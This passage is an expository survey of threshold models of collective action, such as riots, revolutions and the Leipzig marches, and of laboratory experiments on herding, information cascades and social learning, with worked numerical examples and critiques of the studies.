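In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming "a crowd of radicals" for the full riot and "a demented troublemaker" for the broken window.

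The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by period t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. If 30 percent have acted so far, next period's share is the share of people with thresholds of 30 percent or less. The process stops when the two are equal.

Small differences can also matter when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 percent and varied the spread. In his model, about 4 percent of people eventually riot if the standard deviation is 12 points, but practically everyone does if it is 12.5, because slightly more people then have very low thresholds. The two crowds look similar after five periods, when 4 percent have joined in the first and 5 percent in the second. The second crowd's share reaches 10 percent by the thirteenth period, and six periods later everyone has joined.

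Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and 100 of them gather at random. Granovetter calculated that about half of such crowds would produce at most one rioter, usually because nobody with a threshold of 0 was there. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

### When everyone's threshold falls

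In an illustration that adds a rising danger, people's thresholds for leaving a place initially range evenly from 20 to 80 percent, and all fall together as the danger grows. Anyone out for an unrelated reason comes back if the share of people out is below her threshold.

After a fall of 19 points, thresholds range from 1 to 61 percent. Nobody leaves, because even the most nervous person is waiting for 1 percent of the others to go. If 2 percent are out, only 1.7 percent of people have thresholds that low, so the share who are out shrinks back to zero. But if 3 percent are out, the share rises to 3.3 percent, then 3.9 percent, and so on until the place is empty. The tipping point, above which departures lead to more departures, is 2.5 percent.

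The last column of the table assumes a group of 40, each with a 1 percent chance of being out in any given week for an unrelated reason.

| Fall in thresholds | Lowest threshold | Tipping point | Weekly chance that accidental absences empty the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20% | 50% | practically zero |
| 10 points | 10% | 25% | practically zero |
| 15 points | 5% | 12.5% | 3 in a million |
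| 18 points | 2% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 19 points | 1% | 2.5% | 6% |

Someone who counted only departures would see no change from the top of the table to the bottom. If people who left by accident could never return, the group would be even more fragile, and after a fall of 19 points an accidental loss of just over 1 percent would be enough.

Once thresholds have fallen by slightly more than 20 points, the place empties without any accident. After a fall of 20.6 points, 1 percent of people will leave without seeing anyone else go. The share who have left then rises to 3 percent, 5, 10, 18, 31, 52, 88 and finally 100.

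Making the place as safe as it was at the start would not bring anyone back, because thresholds would again range from 20 to 80 percent, but 100 percent of people would have left. The first person would return only when the highest threshold passed 100 percent, so thresholds would have to rise by 40 points from the level at which everyone left.

The switch is this sudden because the thresholds all lie within 60 points of one another. If they were spread over 125 points, so that some people would stay whatever the others did, each additional point of danger would cause only another 4 percent to leave. Groups of very similar people are therefore the most likely to stay for a long time and then leave all at once.

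### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

Thresholds are hard to observe, and people sometimes have reason to conceal them. Kuran (1989) used this in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their leaders.

In Kuran's model, each person privately prefers either the government or the opposition and chooses which to support in public. Supporting either side brings rewards that grow with the number of its supporters, but people dislike misrepresenting their views. Those who most dislike the government therefore switch to the opposition while it still looks small, and others wait until it looks large. A hated government can have unanimous public support until someone switches.

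Kuran compares societies that look equally calm. In one example, the opposition's expected support would have to jump from zero to more than 50 percent to start a revolution, which 80 percent would eventually support. In another, a jump to just over 20 percent would start a revolution that everyone eventually joined. He measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the jump needed to start it, which gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second.

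More discontent doesn't necessarily start a revolution in this model, since unhappy people may still be afraid to go first. A government can weaken itself by becoming less repressive, because critics then face less risk. Kuran thinks this happened in France and in Iran, where the Shah allowed the press more freedom and wavered over using force. He puts more weight on coincidence in the Russian case. On the day the uprising began in Petrograd, people were queueing for food, an industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, and women were leaving their factories to march for Women's Day. Inexperienced recruits had replaced most of the regiments that normally guarded the capital.

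There is good evidence that these revolutions were surprising. The CIA judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before he fled. In December 1978, a month before the Shah left, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that people his age would not live to see Russia's revolution.

The evidence that people had been hiding their opposition is weaker, because much of it comes from accounts they gave afterwards. Kuran himself points out that people have reason to exaggerate how early they turned against a government that has fallen, so some of the hidden discontent that historians find may not have been real.

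Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same explanation to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising. In Caplin and Leahy's account of crashes, by contrast, information stays private because people stick to their routines, and no one needs to pretend.

### Monday evenings in Leipzig

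In 1953, the East German government violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people, and there were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. Then, as Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, starting on 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 took part on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations that took place in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She argues that they revealed hidden information about how bad the regime was, which undermined its hold on power. She uses "informational cascade" for a process in which people's choices make private information public, whereas Bikhchandani and colleagues define an information cascade as one in which choices stop revealing anything.

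A larger crowd can also make each protester safer. If the police can arrest 1,000 people in an evening, each marcher has a 20 percent chance of arrest in a crowd of 5,000 and a 0.3 percent chance in a crowd of 300,000. Someone who has learned nothing new about the government may therefore join a march that she would have avoided a month earlier. The growth of the Leipzig marches fits both explanations.

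Turnout at the demonstrations fell once the regime had lost its power, even though marching was presumably safer by then. Lohmann attributes the fall to the demonstrations having less left to reveal. But the protesters had also achieved much of what they wanted, so they would have had less reason to march anyway. The decline therefore does not clearly favour the information explanation.

Learning from a protest can also drive people away. Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, argue that social media helped France's Yellow Vests discover how many people were willing to protest, but also helped the radicals among them find one another and coordinate violence, which put moderates off. Granovetter's basic model rules out this reversal, because each person in it joins as long as at least a minimum number of others have.

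The threshold model also leaves out anticipation, because people in it respond to how many have already acted without considering how many will act later. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey study people who look ahead. They become more optimistic about success when others participate early and less optimistic after a slow start. They also have a reason to wait and see how many others take part.

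Expectations alone can determine how likely a protest is to succeed. In an example from Lohmann's 1997 article, each of ten people has a private cost of protesting that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and everyone gains 1 if at least three protest. A person should join if her cost is less than the probability that her participation will be decisive. If nobody expects anyone else to join, nobody does. But if everyone expects the others to join when their costs are below 0.036, each person does best by following the same rule. The same is true of a cutoff of 0.28. The protest succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time with the lower cutoff and 57 percent with the higher one, although the people, costs and benefits are the same.

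### When people see only those they know

Granovetter's basic model puts the crowd in one square, where everybody can see everybody else. When he simulated crowds in which people gave extra weight to their friends' behaviour, thresholds of 0 to 99 usually led to one rioter instead of 100. This chain reaction is easy to interrupt because it depends on each person joining in turn.

In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), Duncan Watts models people who see only their own contacts and act once a certain share of them have acted. Suppose everyone leaves when at least a fifth of their contacts have left. Someone with five or fewer contacts will follow a single departure, while someone with six needs to see two. One departure can spread widely only if enough of the people who would follow a single contact are linked to each other.

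The table applies Watts's condition to a very large network with random links, starting from one departure by a randomly chosen person.

| Average number of contacts | Further departures caused by each early one | Chance that nearly everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 87% |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 38% |
| 5.7 | 1.03 | 11% |
| 5.8 | 0.99 | practically zero |
| 8 | 0.34 | practically zero |

People with more contacts are less likely to follow a single departure, because it is a smaller share of what they see. But more contacts also help a cascade spread once it is large enough. Just below the limit, most departures affect hardly anyone, but about one in nine empties the network. The person who starts such a cascade need not be unusually influential, and her departure looks the same as those that have little effect.

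An observer would need to know people's thresholds and who is watching whom to foresee a large cascade in this model. The difference between 5.7 and 5.8 contacts would be very hard to detect in a real group. In very sparse networks, cascades fail instead because people form small, separate clusters, so a departure in one can't reach the others.

### Thresholds compared with information cascades

People in the standard information cascade model reason carefully about what others know. A threshold model assumes only that each person acts after a certain number of others have, and it does not specify why. The reason could be safety, fear of embarrassment, a shortage of cash at a bank, or something the person has inferred from the others' choices.

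Cascade and threshold models can both produce a long calm followed by an abrupt switch. In the earlier example of a rising loss, people herded on staying until the choices of about two people revealed their signals, and then the herd collapsed. A record of when each person left could look much like the record from a group whose thresholds had been falling.

Information cascades and threshold models differ more clearly in what happens after contrary news. Information cascades are fragile, so one reassuring public report may stop some people from leaving. In the falling-threshold illustration, a report that raised everyone's threshold by a few points would have no effect after the place had emptied. A warning that lowered thresholds by one point would also have no visible effect if they had already fallen by 10 points, but it would empty the place if they had already fallen by 19.5.

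Kuran's model implies that people might start protesting if a survey showed that many citizens secretly opposed the government, even if they learned nothing new about the government itself. In the binary cascade model, the survey would affect what people do only if they could infer from it what others know about which option is better.

An experimenter could separate the two with the test suggested earlier for Bob, by telling people for certain whether they are in danger and then seeing whether they still follow others out. Counting responses to successive departures is less reliable, because someone who leaves after the tenth departure could have reached a threshold or could be double counting, like Eyster and Rabin's naive herders.

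In *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) tested whether higher expected turnout makes people more willing to take part. Before two right-wing rallies in Germany, they changed activists' beliefs about turnout at the rallies and at left-wing counter-rallies, then measured whether the activists intended to go. Expecting more people on their own side made left-wing activists more willing to protest and right-wing activists less willing. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, the same researchers also report that the size of the opposing group made no difference.

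The right-wing activists responded in the opposite way to what threshold models of protest assume, perhaps because they thought a well-attended rally didn't need them. The left-wing response fits a threshold model, but it could reflect greater safety, the appeal of a large crowd or a belief that the cause was more likely to succeed. Modellers therefore can't assume that one person's participation encourages another's, even at the same kind of event.

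### Prediction or hindsight

Critics can fairly object that threshold models can explain anything. If a crowd riots, there must have been enough people with low thresholds, and if it doesn't, there must have been a gap in the thresholds. Granovetter acknowledged that inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they acted is "tautological" as an explanation. He suggested using those thresholds to find out which kinds of people act early, and then predicting what would happen in other groups.

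David Dozier tested a threshold model in a 1977 dissertation, which Granovetter describes. His data recorded when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds, the model did far better than standard methods, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. When they explained less than half, it did worse.

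This is the best evidence here that threshold models can predict outcomes, but Granovetter also notes a serious weakness. Some of the characteristics were closely related to the thresholds themselves and could not have been measured before the period began, so a forecaster in 1964 would not have known them.

Political upheavals are harder to study in this way. The sociologist Opp and two co-authors surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and many said they had believed that their participation could make a difference. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded: "The potential for hindsight bias is mind-boggling." Opp replied that the survey still provides more information about protesters' attitudes than Lohmann's model, which has no data behind it. Both criticisms seem right, and neither the survey nor the model provides thresholds measured before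 the protests.

Thresholds would be hard to measure even if everyone answered honestly. To distinguish a standard deviation of 12 points from one of 12.5, a pollster would need accurate answers from well over a thousand people, and would have to know the average just as precisely. When several outcomes are self-consistent, even knowing everyone's costs and benefits wouldn't be enough to predict which one will occur. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) finds this in a model where a violent vanguard tries to persuade people that opposition is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may occur and another in which it certainly won't.

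However, some of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model comes from its unrealistic assumption that people never act before their threshold is reached and always act once it is. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), people instead become more likely to act as the share of others acting approaches and passes their threshold. In the paper's main simulations, someone whose threshold is 10 percentage points above the current share has about a 12 percent chance of acting. People can also change their minds and stop.

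Macy and Evtushenko simulated random crowds with an average threshold of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 12.2 points, where Granovetter had found the jump. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the crowds of 100 ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest fell short of that. When randomness was added to people's decisions, all the crowds of 100 reached full participation within 25 periods. Crowds of 1,000 took 10 periods, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable. In a large group, somebody usually acts early enough to keep the process from stopping at a gap in the thresholds.

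Randomness didn't always make cascades easier to predict. In groups with too few people willing to start, it set off an otherwise impossible cascade in some cases but not in others. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such "spontaneous instigation" may explain surprises like the Arab Spring. They found no cases in which randomness stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

We can therefore more realistically predict how vulnerable a group is than the day it will switch. In the falling-threshold illustration, nobody could know which week the accidental absences would exceed the tipping point, but someone who knew the thresholds could calculate that the weekly risk had risen from 3 in a million to 6 percent. Kuran and Lohmann applied their models to revolutions that had already happened, so their work doesn't show that anyone can estimate such risks in practice. To test this properly,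 researchers would have to rank many groups by vulnerability in advance and then check whether small disturbances emptied the most vulnerable ones more often. They would also have to include groups where nothing happened, which histories of revolutions usually leave out.

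## Experiments on whether people follow others when they should

A threshold model assumes that people respond to what others do, but it doesn't specify whether they should. Laboratory experiments can test whether people follow others when they should, because the experimenter knows what every participant has seen and can work out the best choice.

### Balls and urns

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first experiment on information cascades, using an urn game much like the one Baltag and colleagues later analysed. Participants took turns seeing a ball in private and then announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. Each ball indicated the correct urn with a probability of two thirds.

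If the first two guesses match, the third person should repeat them whatever ball she sees. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses were lopsided enough to justify one. Under the binary model, one in five cascades should settle on the wrong urn at this precision, even if nobody makes a mistake.

These results don't show that participants reasoned as the theory says. When all signals are equally precise, a person who counts the earlier guesses, adds her own ball and goes with the majority makes the same choices as one who uses Bayes' rule. To tell the two methods apart, an experimenter needs urns in which one colour is stronger evidence than the other. Suppose one urn has 9 white balls and 1 black, and the other has 6 white and 4 black. Two white balls and one black favour the first urn by a simple count, but Bayes' rule gives the second a probability of 64 percent, because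 a black ball is four times as likely to come from it.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether cascades come from Bayesian reasoning and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. That rule can account for a good part of any herd. When a herd is right and signals have a precision of two thirds, two thirds of its members have a signal that agrees with the herd and would have made the same choice alone. Only the choices of people whose own signal disagrees with the herd can show whether anyone is following others.

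### How strong the evidence has to be

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. He grouped decisions in which people had seen the same earlier choices and had the same signal, and checked how often the signal was wrong. If it was wrong in 60 of 100 such cases, going against it would have paid 60 percent of the time. This measure doesn't assume that the earlier participants were rational. If their choices were careless, following them would have paid less often, and the measure would reflect that.

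People should go against their own signal once it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1. When following others would have been more profitable, most participants did not do it.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in the measure. In a small sample, signals can by chance be wrong more or less often than the urns imply. In four of the experimental treatments, this made it look profitable for the first person in line to bet against her own signal, which can't be right. Participants knew the true contents of the urns, so Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used those instead of the signal frequencies in the sample, and took only people's choices from the data. They also rebuilt the data set, keeping about 95 percent of it the same.

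| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 29,923 | 30,683 |
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong when half of people go against it | 68% | 61% |
| Share who followed others when it paid | 44% | 60% |

The flaw mattered in simulations of players who made random mistakes but understood perfectly how much others' choices were worth. The original method made these players look biased too, with a break-even point of 56 to 66 percent instead of 50.

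The corrected figures still show that people follow others too little. Participants followed others 60 percent of the time when they should have, compared with 92 percent for following their own signal when that was best. But the mistakes cost less than Weizsäcker's figures suggest. Participants earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have earned when following others was best, and 93 percent when following their own signal was best.

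The difference between 68 and 61 percent affects whether cascades start. In Anderson and Holt's set-up, if the first two people follow their own balls and both guess against the third person's ball, the chance that her ball is misleading is 67 percent. The average participant would join the cascade at that point if the corrected estimate of 61 percent is right, but would just fail to join if Weizsäcker's estimate of 68 percent is right.

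People are more willing to follow a herd as it gets longer. Weizsäcker's web appendix shows that in games where everyone so far has chosen the same option, early participants mostly stick to their own signals, while later ones are fairly quick to learn from others. In cases where going against their own signal would have improved their expected payoff, people did so much less often when earlier choices were mixed. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues think people do better in the situations that theory predicts because the evidence there is more valuable, not because it is easier to read.

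### Adding up the same evidence

In the urn experiments, people who count the same evidence several times usually make the right choice anyway, since copying the majority is usually best. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) used a game in which overcounting would be visible. Each participant got a private whole number, positive or negative, and saw what earlier participants had entered. She then had to enter the sum of her own number and the private numbers of everyone before her. Participants earned more the closer they came to the correct sum.

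When participants moved one at a time, the task was easy. Suppose Ann has 3, Bob has −1 and Carol has 4. Ann enters 3, and Bob adds his −1 to it and enters 2. Bob's entry already includes Ann's number, so Carol only has to add her 4 to it and enter 6. If she added both earlier entries to her own number, she would enter 9 and count Ann's number twice.

About 75 percent of participants got this right. Most of the rest overcounted, but this did little harm. Participants earned 76 percent of the maximum and would have earned 71 percent by ignoring everyone else. Even those who added correctly overcounted in effect, because the entry they relied on often contained someone else's mistake. They would have done better to shrink that entry toward zero by about 31 percent.

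In the other version, four people moved at a time. Suppose the first four have numbers that sum to 2, and so do the next four. Each person in the second group correctly adds the first group's total to her own number, so the second group's entries sum to 4 × 2 + 2 = 10. The true total of the eight numbers is 4. To find it, someone in the third group has to subtract three times the first group's total from 10. A person who added up every entry would get 12.

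This subtraction is the anti-imitation that Eyster and Rabin's theory of naive herding requires. Participants did it about 35 percent of the time in the third round and 10 percent in the next three, which is more often than one might expect but not often enough to stop the errors from growing. In most games, the final entries were about ten times too far from zero. Participants would have earned far more by entering their own number and ignoring everyone else's. The best simple correction was to shrink what they inferred from others by 98 percent.

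Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers differs from judging a restaurant by its reviews. People might overcount less in a familiar setting, or they might overcount more, because the game makes it unusually easy to see how double counting arises.

### When people know where the evidence came from

People do much better when someone tells them that several opinions rest on one source. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, showed online participants a cartoon version of the urn game. Three characters all said that a bag had been filled from the red urn, in which five sixths of the balls were red. The participant then saw a blue ball and rated how likely each urn was. The three conditions differed in what the characters had seen:

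- If each had seen a different ball and they hadn't spoken, a rational listener would be 96 percent sure of the red urn.
- If each had seen a different ball but also heard the earlier answers, she would be 83 percent sure, since the third character would have said "red" in any case.
- If all three had looked at the same ball, she would be 50 percent sure, because that ball and her own cancel out.

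The 123 participants sided with the characters significantly less when all three had seen the same ball. They did not clearly distinguish characters who had heard one another from those who hadn't. A second experiment with about 400 people gave the same result.

The gap between 96 and 83 percent may be too small to detect, so Whalen and colleagues ran a third experiment in which the gap should have been large. Each urn also held one ball of a colour found in no other urn, and the third character disagreed with the first two. If she had heard them and still disagreed, she had probably seen the ball that identifies the urn. Participants did side with the majority less in this case than when the three hadn't spoken to each other, following the same logic that lets one well-informed person overturn a long herd.

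However, the characters in these experiments said outright what they had seen and heard, so the results show that people can discount shared evidence when they know about it, but not that they would suspect it without being told. In Eyster and colleagues' game, participants knew exactly who had seen whose entries, but had to work out for themselves how much of the evidence overlapped. Most managed this when people moved one at a time, but most failed when four moved at once.

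### Too little and too much at once

People can underweight each choice they see and still overweight a herd. Suppose every private signal has a precision of 0.7, and a depositor treats each withdrawal as worth 40 percent of a signal like her own but ignores that later depositors were copying earlier ones. After two withdrawals, she counts 0.8 of a bad signal, which is less than her own good signal, so she stays when she should leave. After three, she counts 1.2 and leaves. After twelve, she counts 4.8, although the twelve withdrawals are worth only two signals.

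With this rule, she follows too little at the start of a herd and is too confident later. The overconfidence can change her choice if she has unusually good evidence. A signal with a precision of 0.9 provides as much evidence as about 2.6 ordinary signals, so someone with such a signal should go against any herd in this example. Under the 40 percent rule, she would follow the herd once seven people had withdrawn. Eyster and colleagues cite a similar finding from an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer, in which participants with very precise information tended to lose out when a large enough crowd of less informed people contradicted them.

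The 40 percent is only an illustration. In *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) had participants choose between getting a private signal and seeing earlier guesses, and found that participants varied in both rationality and bias. The bias toward one's own signal may also depend on the situation. A 2022 experiment by De Filippis and co-authors found it only when the signal conflicted with what others had done.

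### Copying when the evidence is public

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, found that copying helped people even when everyone could already see all the evidence. In theory, copying has no value in that situation.

The 606 participants tried to tell whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Most played in groups of eight. In each of 20 rounds, everyone guessed the urn's main colour and then got a new draw from it. At the end, one randomly chosen guess paid $20 if it was right and $5 if it was wrong. In one version, participants saw all eight draws after each round. In another, they also saw everyone's guesses. An on-screen table showed the full record, so nobody had to remember it.

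A rational participant would pick whichever colour had come up more often and ignore the others' guesses. She would be right 71 percent of the time in the second round and more than 99 percent in the last, whether or not she could see them. Actual participants did worse in both versions, but they were right about 5 percentage points more often when they could see the others' guesses. The groups also agreed more, by about 10 points.

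The evidence is stronger for greater agreement than for greater accuracy, because the estimated gain in accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points and the true gain could be close to zero. All the sessions without visible guesses took place online, while half of those with visible guesses took place in a laboratory. This difference probably matters little, since the online and laboratory sessions with visible guesses gave very similar results.

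Others' guesses could help because people are unreliable at counting balls. Even in the second round, with only eight draws, about 16 percent of participants failed to choose the more common colour. Mistakes were most frequent when the two colours were close in number. In those cases, participants chose the better-supported colour 73 percent of the time if they saw only draws and 79 percent if they also saw guesses. When one colour was far ahead, they paid almost no attention to one another's guesses.

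Agranov and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a simple model. In it, the chance that a person guesses red is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βS + γA)).

S is red's lead in draws divided by n^ψ, where n is the number of draws so far. A is the last guess of one other group member, picked at random, and equals 1 for red and −1 for green. β and γ measure how strongly people respond to S and A, respectively. Under Bayes' rule, ψ would be zero because only the lead matters, but people find a lead of two less convincing after 200 draws than after two draws.

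For participants who saw both draws and guesses, the estimates are β = 1.27, γ = 0.65 and ψ = 0.63. Suppose red leads by 4 after 40 draws. A person who ignored the others would guess red 62 percent of the time. Looking at someone who guessed red raises that to 76 percent, while looking at someone who guessed green lowers it to 46 percent. If the whole group behaves like this and the lead stays the same, the share guessing red settles at about 66 percent. This modest gain exists only because people still respond to the draws, since a group that only copied would learn nothing from new ones.

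Participants who did well on a short reasoning test used others' guesses at least as much as those who did badly. Among the low scorers, those who responded more to others when the colours were close were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who responded less. Among the high scorers, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. These differences don't prove that copying caused the better results, since people who pay more attention might both copy more and count better.

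Other groups saw only their own draws. Participants were right about 8 percentage points more often when they could also see one another's guesses, and roughly another 8 points more often when they could see one another's draws instead of guesses. Group size mattered only when draws were public. Groups of eight did about 6.5 points better than groups of four when both draws and guesses were public, but when only guesses were public, the difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant.

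Relying on others hurt participants in the four-at-a-time version of Eyster and colleagues' number game but helped somewhat in Agranov's experiment, partly because the tasks differ. In the number game, entries could grow without limit as people added them up, and nobody could check them against the original numbers. Agranov's participants chose between two colours and could always look at the draws again.

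### Choosing when to act

In all these experiments, the rules fixed when each person had to choose, but Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2012), in *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games*, let people wait. An investment was equally likely to return 10 units or nothing, and each participant had a signal about it that was right 70 percent of the time. Investing cost 3.5 or 6.5 units. In each round, everyone who hadn't yet invested saw how many others had, and could invest or keep waiting. Each round of delay cut any profit or loss by 10 percent.

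In a pair where both players face the high cost, a player with a good signal has the same dilemma as Ann, who had heard a warning about the bank and wanted to see what Bob would do first. Investing at once gains her 0.5 units on average. Waiting is worth about 1.02 units times the probability that a partner with a good signal invests at once. In equilibrium, that probability is 49 percent, which makes the two options equal in value. In a group of ten, a player who waits can watch nine others, so she should invest at once only 7 percent of the time.

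Participants invested immediately 38 percent of the time in pairs and 39 percent of the time in groups of ten. Their behaviour in pairs was fairly close to the theory, but they didn't seem to realise that they could gain more by waiting in a larger group. When some players had low costs and would be eager to invest, high-cost players with good signals should almost always have let them go first, but about 35 percent invested immediately.

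Others waited even though nothing they could learn would have changed their decision. A low-cost player with a good signal, playing in a pair, would expect a profit of 1.5 units even if the other player had a bad signal. More than a fifth of such players still delayed.

Waiting was costly, yet many of those who waited made too little use of what they saw. In groups of ten where everyone had high costs, players with good signals should have invested after seeing two others do so, given how people behaved. The typical player needed to see five or six, although that estimate is imprecise. After four others had invested, the observed behaviour implies about a 93 percent chance that the investment was good, but only 37 percent of players in that position invested, in a sample of just 19 decisions.

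In an earlier experiment that Ivanov and colleagues describe, the people with the strongest signals did act first, but the timing revealed less than it could have. Two people each got a number from −4 to 4 and had to guess whether the sum was positive. In theory, someone with 4 or −4 should guess in the first round, someone with 3 or −3 in the second, and so on, which would reveal each number exactly. In practice, people with a 3 commonly guessed in the first round too.

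Outside such games, people may not know how good their information is and have to rely on how confident they feel. Tump, Pleskac and Kurvers (2020), in *Wise or mad crowds?*, studied people who could decide at any time and see the choices of those who had already decided. More confident people tended to decide sooner. This helps those who decide later if confidence goes with accuracy, because they see the best-informed choices first, but if the most confident people are wrong, their mistakes can influence everyone who decides after them.

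### When copying reduces excessive caution

People who learn by trial and error can become too cautious. Suppose a risky option pays more on average than a safe one. Someone who gets a bad result from the risky option avoids it from then on and never finds out that she was unlucky, while someone who gets a good result keeps choosing it and soon corrects any excess optimism. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. It is strongest in people who react sharply to their latest result and rarely retry an option that seems worse.

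Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, found that copying the majority can reduce excessive caution even when most people in a group have become too cautious. They had 185 people choose repeatedly between safe and risky options alone, and 400 do so in groups of two to eight. Group members could see what others chose but not how much those choices earned. When the risky option was better on average, being in a group reduced people's tendency to avoid it.

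The explanation depends on copying being weak. In the model that best fitted the data, others' choices determined only about 8 to 12 percent of a person's decision, though the majority had a disproportionately large share of that influence. Suppose a person who has had a bad result would try the risky option again only 5 percent of the time on her own, and 30 percent of her group is choosing it. With a copying weight of 10 percent and a typical degree of conformity, she tries it 6.7 percent of the time, which gives her a third more chances to discover that it is good, even though most of the group is playing safe. As more people discover this, the risky option can become the majority choice, and conformity then makes people more likely to choose it.

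In simulations with stronger copying and more conformity, groups could get stuck on either option, depending on where they started. Copying encouraged much less risk-taking when the risky option was worse, because people who tried it again were usually disappointed.

That safeguard depends on frequent feedback and losses small enough to learn from. A depositor who keeps her money in a failing bank because her neighbours do may get a good result every month until she loses everything. Her experience would then support the decision to stay until it was too late to withdraw.

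## How people respond to others when each further step is riskier

In the urn experiments, a wrong guess costs the same on every turn, but in the balloon task each pump is more likely to burst the balloon than the one before. A player who knew the rule would stop at 64 pumps. Several experiments have added other people to this task or similar ones.

### Seeing where others stop

Tomova and Pessoa had 52 students meet in groups of four and then play in separate rooms. For each balloon, a student chose how many times to pump it, saw three numbers that supposedly came from the others but were supplied by the computer, and could then change her choice. Two of the three numbers were 75 or more on risky trials and 53 or fewer on cautious trials. The third was always fairly close to 64.

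Students chose 64.0 pumps on average before seeing their peers' choices, probably because the experimenters had told them that 64 was typical. Seeing risky peers' choices raised the average by 6.0 pumps, and seeing cautious peers' choices lowered it by 4.5. When all three peers chose numbers near 64, the average hardly changed.

Following the others cost students very little. Under the uniform burst rule, the best plan is 64 pumps, which earns 32 units on average, and a plan d pumps away from 64 earns d²/128 units less. The average upward shift cost about 0.28 units, or 0.9 percent of expected earnings, and the average downward shift cost about 0.16 units, or 0.5 percent. The experimenters paid students for one randomly chosen balloon at 32 cents a unit, so the shifts cost about 9 cents and 5 cents. Individual students varied a good deal, and one who moved 20 pumps away from 64 would have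 given up about 10 percent of expected earnings.

The experiment shows that people move toward others' choices when they have little to lose by doing so, but it can't show how far they would follow others into a mistake that could lose them a lot. The students also committed to a number of pumps in advance, so nobody had to decide after 60 pumps whether to risk another.

In an online experiment from *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?* (Daneshi and Brass, 2025), people had to decide when to stop inflating a balloon as the risk of it bursting grew. The analysis covers 97 people, who each inflated 160 balloons by holding down a key in a virtual room with five computer-generated companions. For each balloon, none, one, three or five of the companions also played, and the participant could see their scores and any bursts. People held the key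 down longer when more companions were playing, and longer still when the companions took risks. Their scores also rose with the number of companions, which suggests that most people had been stopping too early when they played alone.

The paper gives average stopping times of 4.5 seconds for risk-taking companions and 6 seconds for cautious ones, but describes the risk-takers as holding on longer. The two numbers are probably swapped. If so, the risk-takers stopped at about the best time, which Daneshi and Brass put at roughly 6 seconds, and copying them was a good idea.

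People burst fewer balloons when more companions were playing, even though they held on longer, which should cause more bursts. They may have become more consistent, with fewer very long attempts. Or the average stopping time may leave out burst balloons, in which case fewer bursts would by themselves raise the average. When the companions took risks, people held on longer and burst more balloons, as expected.

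The reported rankings also imply that each of the 97 people scored lowest when playing alone, which is surprisingly uniform for a game of chance. The paper prints the same test result for scores and stopping times, so at least one may be a copying error. The direction of the main effect is more believable than its size.

Participants could have been learning from their companions. The instructions said that everyone's balloons were of the same quality on each trial, so someone who saw five balloons still intact after five seconds could reasonably think this batch was strong. The companions' decisions to keep going provided no such evidence, because a program had set their stopping times. Participants didn't know this.

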